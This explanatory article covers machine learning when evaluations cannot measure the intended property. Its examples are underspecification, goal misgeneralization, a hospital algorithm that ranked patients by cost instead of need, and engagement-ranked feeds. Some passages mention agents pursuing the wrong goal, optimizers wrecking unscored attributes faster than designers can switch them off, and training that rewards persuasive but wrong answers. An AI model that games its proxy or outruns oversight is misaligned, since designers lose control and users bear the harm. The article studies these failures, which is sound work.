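# Machine learning when the evaluation cannot measure the intended property

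## How machine learning finds a system by scoring candidates

Machine learning builds computer programs by search. Designers set up a large family of possible programs, decide how to score each one, and have a computer look for one with a high score, instead of writing the program's rules themselves. Spam filters, recommender systems, credit scoring models and chatbots are all built this way.

If the score measures what the designers want, a thorough search tends to produce a useful program. But the search returns a high-scoring program even if the score measures something else, and the designers may see no sign in the result that they have the wrong program.

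### The three parts of the design loop

*A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) divides every learning algorithm into representation, evaluation and optimization. Its example is a spam filter, which takes the words of an email as input and labels the email as spam or not spam.

Representation is the formal language in which the computer writes its candidate filters. The choice of language determines the hypothesis space, which Blockeel defines in the encyclopedia entry *Hypothesis space* as all the hypotheses that the system might return. The system cannot return a filter outside this space, however good that filter would be. A neural network, for example, is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, and each setting of the weights is one candidate.

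An evaluation procedure is anything that gives each candidate a score, such as the share of sample emails it sorts correctly. The procedure can be a set of labelled examples, a suite of tests, ratings from people, or a reward function, which is a formula that turns a program's behaviour into a number.

The search method is optimization, usually by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the score, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

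These parts make up a design loop in which developers choose a hypothesis space and an evaluation procedure, run the search and keep the best-scoring candidate. Alex Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, pointed out that this is an unusual way to make things. He wrote that a visitor would be surprised to find a chopstick factory where one department made chopsticks of various shapes while another examined each one and sent back only a narrow reward signal. Engineers design microwaves and air conditioners from an understanding of how the parts behave, and Flint would like to see more AI built that way. He also explained that the loop took hold because, for many problems, it is easier to recognise a good solution than to design one.

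Companies still use this loop to build the largest language models, but they now run it several times, with a different score each time. In the stages described by Lambert (2026) in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, pre-training scores a model on predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the web. Later stages may score it with a reward model, a second program trained on people's comparisons of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or with automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning stage uses about a million practice environments and that big runs occupy more than 10,000 processors for weeks. He thinks that, on balance, this stage now uses more computing power than pre-training. A growing share of the effort therefore goes into searching for models that do well on scores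 somebody had to devise.

### Cats and dogs

The loop works for telling cats from dogs in photographs. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed this task as a test to keep automated programs off websites. Visitors had to pick out the cats from 12 photographs, drawn from three million supplied by the pet-adoption site Petfinder. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The designers expected computers to fail because nobody knew how to write rules that separate cats from dogs.

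Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, trained a classifier on labelled Asirra photographs of cats and dogs and got 82.7% of them right. His hypothesis space consisted of support-vector machines, which draw a boundary between two groups of examples, in this case using colour and texture. The evaluation procedure was agreement with the labels. At that accuracy the program passed the full 12-photograph test 10.3% of the time, compared with the 0.2% that Elson and colleagues had estimated for a machine-vision attack. Later neural networks made telling cats from dogs routine.

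The *intended property* is what the designers want the system to have or bring about, in this case the ability to name the animal in any such photograph. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, when one is available for comparison. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that designers score in place of the intended property, here agreement with the labels on a sample of photographs. Scoring candidates worked well here because people can supply ground truth for every picture, so the proxy is very close to the intended property. If a failed Asirra test usually means one misjudged photograph, the human pass rate implies about one wrong label in 3,000.

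### Candidates that the score cannot separate

For many tasks no one can supply such labels. Let V(h) be the degree to which a candidate h has the intended property, and let O(h) be everything the evaluator observes about h. The score can depend only on those observations, so it has the form E(h) = s(O(h)), where s is the evaluator's scoring rule. If two candidates a and b look the same to the evaluator, so that O(a) = O(b), then E(a) = E(b) for every scoring rule s, even though V(a) and V(b) may be far apart.

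Suppose a company wants a program that translates Hungarian into English, and the only available judge can't read Hungarian. The judge scores the English text out of 10 for how well it reads. V is the share of sentences whose meaning the translation preserves.

| Candidate | What the judge observes | Score E | Intended property V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and fluent | Fluent English | 9 | 95% |
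| B: fluent, but makes up much of the content | Fluent English | 9 | 40% |
| C: accurate but clumsy | Clumsy English | 6 | 95% |
| D: garbled | Broken English | 2 | 10% |

A search for the highest score ends at A or B, and running it for longer does not help because there is no higher score to find. Which of the two it returns depends on the other parts of the loop. If no program in the hypothesis space can translate accurately and fluently, the search returns B, even though C is far more useful. If the space contains both A and B, the result depends on which one the search method reaches. A weak search might even do better than a strong one by stopping at C. Domingos similarly remarks that, in learning generally, a modest local optimum may be better than the global one because the objective is only a proxy for the true goal.

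A finer scale than marks out of 10 would not help, and neither would a thousand more pages of English from each program. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the statistical form of this point, in which the observations may involve chance. If each possible set of observations has the same probability under one hypothesis as under the other, no decision rule that uses only those observations can do better than guessing which hypothesis is true. Statisticians call such hypotheses non-identifiable, and even unlimited data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The theorem assumes that the hypothesis space contains such a pair, which is a reasonable assumption for a large neural network. Choosing between A and B requires either a new kind of observation, such as the marks of a judge who reads Hungarian, or a reason independent of the score to expect A over B.

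Experiments show that when candidates score equally well, the search method can determine which one is chosen. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a standard epidemic model. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. A disease with β = 1.25 per day and D = 1 day grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with β = 0.3 per day and D = 20 days. In the model, about 2% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 53% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early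 data by gradient descent and got equally good fits whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the search started.

They found a similar effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a program's arbitrary starting choices. The copies performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A designer could not have used the standard scores to decide which copy to prefer.

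The choice of algorithm, like the starting point, affects which system training finds. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimizer retained more of the earlier versions than networks trained with two common alternatives. They also stored what they had learned in fewer dimensions, even when they started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues liken these small demonstrations to thought experiments, but the results fit Domingos's 2012 statement that the optimization technique helps determine the result when the evaluation has more than one optimum.

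When a score barely constrains what counts as a good answer, training can produce very different models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as its reward. He ran this 60 times from the same model, with the same prompts in the same order, and every run produced a different model. Some claimed human-like feelings, and one produced hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and because the rater changed along with the model, the runs did not all optimize the same fixed score.

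Search methods tend to favour some candidates over others with the same score, and some researchers are trying to predict which. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to compare programs that reason about how to earn reward with programs that earn high reward without such reasoning, and suggests that more varied training favours the first kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such predictions are still far from reliable. If they became reliable, designers could use them as the independent reason for expecting A over B.

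### Overfitting and new conditions

Two better-known problems resemble this one. The more familiar is overfitting, in which a program learns accidental quirks of its training examples. Domingos gives the example of a learner that returns a classifier that is 100% accurate on its training data but 50% accurate on fresh data, when it could have returned one that was 75% accurate on both. The score measures the intended property, but the sample is too small for the number of candidates. Designers can detect overfitting by holding back some examples for a final test, and can reduce it by using more data.

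A classifier counts as bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a given bad classifier labels all n random examples correctly is less than (1 − ε)^n, and the chance that at least one bad classifier among |H| candidates does so is less than |H|(1 − ε)^n. With a million candidates and ε at 10%, 200 examples bring this bound below one in a thousand. The argument fails for the Hungarian translator because B is as likely as A to pass each inspection, however many pages the judge reads. Held-back pages would not expose B either, since its English is just as fluent there.

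The other problem arises when a system meets conditions that it did not meet in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, reaching the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. When this correlation no longer held, the agent still went to the end of the level instead of the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives several examples from working systems and stresses that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

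There is some overlap, because a coin-seeker and an end-seeker may also earn equal scores in training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a flawed specification from an underspecified one, which several goals fit on the training data even though they differ on new data. The designers of the coin game could fix the problem by moving the coin during training, which would give the two agents different rewards, but they have to think of doing so. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) found that accuracy on familiar data cannot by itself guide the choice of a model for unfamiliar data. The translation company could not separate A from B by changing the texts, because its judge would give them equal marks on any text.

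### Three ways a measurement can fail

A score can come apart from the intended property for different reasons, and the reason largely settles what the designers can do about it.

In the simplest case, someone recorded the wrong quantity. For example, a hospital wants to know which patients most need care, but its database records how much each patient's care cost. Need is hard to define exactly, but doctors can examine patients and count their illnesses, so better measurements exist or could be collected. If somebody notices the mismatch, they can fix it by training the program to predict one of those measurements instead.

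In other cases, the score captures only part of the intended property. A video site can count the minutes people spend watching, which partly reflect their enjoyment but not their regret the next morning. If the measured and omitted parts compete, a search that raises the measured part can lower the omitted part, and a theorem gives conditions under which it must. Adding measurements helps, but designers can rarely be sure they have included everything that matters.

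The hardest failures come when the evaluator cannot observe or judge the property at all. Flint cites paired questions from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, including "Is this argument convincing?" and "Is this argument correct?" A panel of readers can judge whether any argument is convincing, and designers can train a program on the panel's answers. When the panel cannot judge correctness, designers have no ground truth to train on, and scoring for convincingness rewards persuasive bad arguments as well as sound ones. The translation company could solve this problem by hiring someone who reads Hungarian, but nobody has yet found a comparable evaluator for questions such as whether an advanced AI model is safe.

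## A hospital algorithm that scored patients by cost instead of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems rely on commercial algorithms to identify who should get them. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

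Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies the tool as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product. The algorithm predicted its target well, but the target was the cost of a patient's care rather than the need for it. Recording the wrong quantity is the simplest of the three kinds of measurement failure.

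### How the algorithm chose patients

The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, because it is the difference between what happens to a patient with the extra care and what would have happened without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The developers of this algorithm in turn used future cost as a proxy for need.

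The algorithm computes a risk score from one year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out of the inputs. The label, which is the value the algorithm is trained to predict, is the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically marked patients for enrolment in the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's primary-care doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit.

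### Equal scores, unequal health

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, scores and label. They also had health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of whom had insurance.

Their main test was calibration. If R is the risk score and Y is some outcome, the algorithm is calibrated across the two groups when

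E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

An algorithm is calibrated for an outcome if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. It can be calibrated for one outcome and not for another, so the researchers checked both cost and health.

Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who compared the predictions only with actual costs would have found little wrong.

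Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Clinic and laboratory measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

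That second figure is idealised. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. It also swapped White patients only for Black patients, never for sicker White patients below the cutoff. Algorithms the researchers retrained on other labels produced a smaller change.

### Why accurate cost predictions understated need

Cost is an imperfect stand-in for need. Sicker people cost more on average, but a health system spends money on a patient only if the patient both needs care and gets it. To get care, the patient has to reach the clinic, find time away from work or children, and trust the doctor enough to come back. The doctor has to take the complaint seriously and order treatment.

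Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients face more obstacles at several of these points, even when they have insurance. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, and the patients with Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

At the hospital, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients also had lower spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

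A simplified example shows how this affects the scores. Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient costs $1,800 less than an equally sick White patient. With four conditions each, the White patient costs $12,000 and the Black patient $10,200, so a perfect predictor of cost ranks the White patient higher. If k is the cost per condition and d is the spending gap, two patients with the same predicted cost have illness counts related by

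H(Black) = H(White) + d/k.

Here d/k is 0.6, so Black patients need an average of 4.6 conditions to get the score that White patients get with four. The formula does not include prediction error, so a more accurate cost predictor would not change the gap. Leaving race out of the inputs does not remove the gap either, because the inputs include past spending, which already reflects unequal access.

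Adding an input can make an algorithm's scores less useful when the algorithm predicts a proxy, such as arrest in place of criminal behaviour. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that developers should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For the hospital, distance from a clinic might be such an input. If people who live far away spend less on care but are sicker, adding distance would improve the cost predictions but worsen the ranking by need.

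Researchers call this mismatch label bias. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls it pervasive and uses the cost algorithm as its healthcare example. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that it is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. The usual checks compare predictions with the label, and in this case the label measured cost instead of need.

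Enrollment figures suggest that doctors did little to correct the scores, though in principle they could have. UnitedHealth called the algorithm "just one of many data elements" in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, close to the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

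### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each algorithm on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

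| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first algorithm and the last, though someone comparing them only on overall predictive performance might have thought the choice unimportant.

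After this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the sample, the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

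Recording the wrong quantity is the easiest failure to repair. The hospital's records already held diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings that tracked need better than cost did. The repair didn't require a new kind of evaluator, a new search method or a formal fairness constraint on the algorithm's output. Such constraints are a common alternative, but *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that they often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups.

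The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, which made the problem hard to notice.

### Checking whether a label measures the concept

Social scientists have long had methods for catching such mismatches, and Jacobs and Wallach proposed in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that computer scientists adopt them. The methods start from a construct, a concept such as need or teaching ability that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, which always involves assumptions.

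Construct reliability is how consistently similar inputs give similar measurements, including at different times. Construct validity is how well the measurements capture the concept. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. They themselves apply the content, discriminant, predictive and consequential tests to the cost label. The other answers in this table are based on the hospital data and the actuaries' comparison.

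| Aspect of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes. Sicker patients cost more on average. |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole concept and nothing else? | No. Cost reflects access to care as well as health. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | It would agree with other algorithms that predict cost, but less well with measures of illness. |
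| Discriminant | Does it pick up other concepts by mistake? | Yes. Its relation to race differs from what health disparities would suggest. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Not equally. Black and White patients with equal predicted costs differ in health. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Weakly. Black patients had 58% more active illnesses but cost only 12% more. |
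| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier White patients. |

Some of these checks would have been easy to misread. Too few Black patients were above the cutoff given how sick they were, but the count alone might have suggested that the algorithm favoured them, because they made up about 18% of that group and only 12% of the sample. Agreement with rival products would also have been misleading. Jacobs and Wallach warn against validating one measure by comparing it with others that nobody has properly tested.

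*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) is more pessimistic about these methods. It argues that cost would have passed a conventional construct-validity evaluation as a well-measured indicator of healthcare use, and that the evaluators would have cleared the algorithm. That could easily happen if they chose use as their construct. If they chose need and ran the tests that Jacobs and Wallach describe, cost would fail several of them. The outcome therefore depends on the evaluators first writing down what they are trying to measure.

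*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns one of the seven aspects into a statistical test. The evaluator names one or more permissible outcomes, each a reasonable stand-in for the real target, and one impermissible outcome that the algorithm should not predict. The algorithm passes only if the data give good evidence that its expected error is larger on the impermissible outcome than on every permissible one. In a university admissions example, the algorithm passed when the impermissible outcome was gender but not when it was race. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive because the test may miss real differences.

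The hospital algorithm might well have passed the test with race as the impermissible outcome, because its predictions tracked spending far more closely than race. To expose the fault, the evaluator would have had to name high spending as impermissible and illness as permissible. The evaluator could do that only if they already doubted the label and had a better one to compare it with.

### Biases in the new labels

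Recorded illness is also an imperfect measure of need. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that substandard care and barriers to access leave illnesses undiagnosed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) says that recorded diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgment or a shortage of resources. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes that isn't in the records. A label that counts diagnoses will miss it for much the same reason that cost did.

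The cost label is still flawed even if this objection is correct. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients more often than White patients, the true gap in health at equal scores was larger than the records showed. Retraining on recorded illness would then probably remove only part of the bias. Laboratory measurements depend less on a doctor's opinion, but someone still has to order the test, and instruments have their own biases. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics.

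Labels based on visits have a related weakness. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) notes that visit counts, like spending, reflect people's means and insurance coverage. Emergency visits may follow a different pattern from routine ones. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients but nearly twice as many emergency visits.

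*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a label of this kind at the University of California's Davis health system. The system's care-management algorithm predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. The team chose this outcome because the health system wanted fewer such events, rather than by comparing possible measures of need.

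Among 114,311 people, the algorithm underpredicted hospital stays for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients relative to White patients. It also underpredicted them for people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The Davis team could find this fault by comparing predictions with recorded hospital stays, group by group. The same check against recorded costs would not have revealed the cost algorithm's main problem, because that algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict.

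Patients' reports are sometimes better labels than clinicians' judgments. Slides published by the National Academies compare two algorithms trained on knee X-rays, one to reproduce clinicians' severity grades and the other to predict how much pain patients report. The second algorithm's predictions account for much of the racial gap in pain that the clinicians' grades leave unexplained. The X-rays contained signs of a physical cause that the standard grades had missed.

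Developers can also compare possible labels before building a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a metric that looks for bias by measuring how readily a model learns from each group's data. Using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, AEquity flagged a difference between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but the difference was not significant when the label was chronic conditions. The method helps developers choose among existing labels, but it cannot identify illnesses that no one recorded.

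### When cost is a reasonable target

In response to the 2019 findings, UnitedHealth said the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is a good defence for some uses, such as forecasting an insurer's spending for the next year, where cost is both the label and the intended property. New York's regulators were concerned about the algorithm's use in helping to decide who got care. In October 2019 they asked the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate when used this way, or else to stop using it.

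Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable thing to predict even for the care programmes, which exist partly to save money. But they cite evidence that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that aimed only to save money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost. In the retraining experiment, that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

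Even a perfect measure of need would not settle who should get a place. Some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse, while some with fewer illnesses may avoid a hospital stay because of the nurse's help. To test whether the neediest patients benefit most, a health system could offer some places at random and compare results across levels of illness.

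## Recommendation systems scored on engagement

Social media platforms hold far more posts than anyone can read, so they use ranking programs to choose what each user sees first. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, which covers actions such as clicking, liking, replying and watching to the end. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and describe the core of such a program as a weighted sum:

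score of a post = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action, and each w is a weight the company chooses. Full systems often add hundreds of other terms.

Engagement measures part of what people want from a feed. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. But people also engage with posts they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

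Unlike the hospital, a platform has no single better number to switch to, because much of what engagement leaves out, such as the effect on a community, is hard to measure.

### A model with omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but can score only some of them. A state of the world is a list of the attributes' values, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The designer's utility U(s) increases with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

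The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes. An optimizer changes the state gradually until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. These compete for users' limited attention and for space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score revenue and quality of engagement. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting value whichever two attributes the designers score.

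Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute, and raise the proxy further. This may be harmless if the lowest values are tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing the proxy is harmful. For any level of utility u, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below if an omitted attribute's minimum possible value is low enough. This holds for every fixed, continuous proxy that increases with each of its attributes, and for every optimizer that pushes the proxy to its limit.

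The theorem requires the set of possible states with utility of at least u to be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Loosely, if the optimizer pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The condition is necessary and sufficient. When it fails, an optimizer can push some proxy to its limit without this guaranteed collapse.

Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy it. Define the sensitivity of attribute i as

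(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on that attribute. The condition holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, ∂C/∂sᵢ never drops below some positive number, and each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and tends to zero.

### Dividing ten units among four attributes

Suppose a platform has ten units of attention to divide among four attributes. True utility is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, and the proxy counts only the first two attributes.

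| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 4, 4) | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| (4, 4, 1, 1) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 0, 0) | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The sensitivity of an attribute with s units is 1/(2√s). At the start this is 0.5 for the scored attributes and 0.25 for the omitted ones, so moving attention towards the scored ones raises utility. The sensitivities are equal when every attribute has 2.5 units. After that, each further transfer lowers utility, but the proxy keeps rising. By (4, 4, 1, 1) the proxy has doubled and utility has returned to its starting value. The last step raises the proxy by 0.47 and lowers utility by 1.53.

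The loss stops there because no attribute can go below zero. The theorem's low floors allow much larger losses. Suppose attributes can be negative, as well-being might be in a hostile community, and −e^(−s) replaces each square root. Utility is then about −2 at (5, 5, 0, 0) and about −297 at (10, 10, −5, −5), although the proxy is only 0.013 higher at the second point.

### Early gains and Goodhart's law

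A careful designer might measure true utility during the first step of the ten-unit example and find that it rises with the proxy. Extending that trend would predict a final utility of 6.69, but the actual figure is 4.47. The early measurement was correct, but it is weak evidence about later steps because the designer took it while the omitted attributes were still plentiful. As the optimizer uses them up, the loss from each further transfer grows.

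This is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. A high score may be partly luck, so the top scorer is usually worse than it looks. A relationship that holds for ordinary values may break down at extreme ones, as it does in the ten-unit example. If the measure and the goal were only correlated, raising the measure may do nothing for the goal. Other people may also manipulate the measure. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American identity-based pages. They mostly reposted content that had already attracted high engagement.

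Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and typically lasts one or two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues give two cases in which a longer test reversed an early result. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and increased within three months. In both cases the early figures were misleading even for the company's own goal of keeping users.

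### Remedies in the model

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, but the rule can be very restrictive. In the ten-unit example, if the last two attributes must each stay at 4, only two units remain for the first two. Those units are already divided in the best way, so the optimizer can improve nothing. The rule is also hard to impose, because the designer would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

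Another remedy is to let the designer watch the state and, at regular intervals, change the proxy or switch the optimizer off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an optimizer could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the designer reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which takes resources from omitted attributes only when it can use them for scored ones. If the designer always scores the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the state changes slowly enough between updates, utility is guaranteed to rise. In the example, the designer would start with the original proxy and stop at 2.5 units each.

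Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if U is concave and C is convex. At each step, the designer scores the most and least sensitive attributes and freezes the others. Starting from (1, 1, 4, 4), the state could move to (2.5, 1, 2.5, 4) and then to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), raising utility from 6 to 6.16 and then to 6.32.

Updating the proxy resembles renegotiating an incomplete contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that parties who lack information often sign such a contract and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The model assumes that the designer can see every attribute and knows how much each one currently matters, but a platform that cannot measure well-being does not know when to change its proxy.

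### What Twitter's ranking selected

Asking users about individual posts is one way to measure what engagement leaves out. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

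Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning and any hostility towards the other side. The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and chronological order in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much each rating varied in the chronological feed.

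| Rating | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

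These results are consistent with engagement being a proxy that measures part of the intended property. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets the ranking selected less than those in the chronological timeline. The comparison accounts for whom people follow, so following angry accounts does not explain the difference. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users return, but readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety.

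The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by what users say they want (*stated preference*) rather than by what their behaviour suggests they want (*revealed preference*). For each user, they scored roughly 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and it made readers happier.

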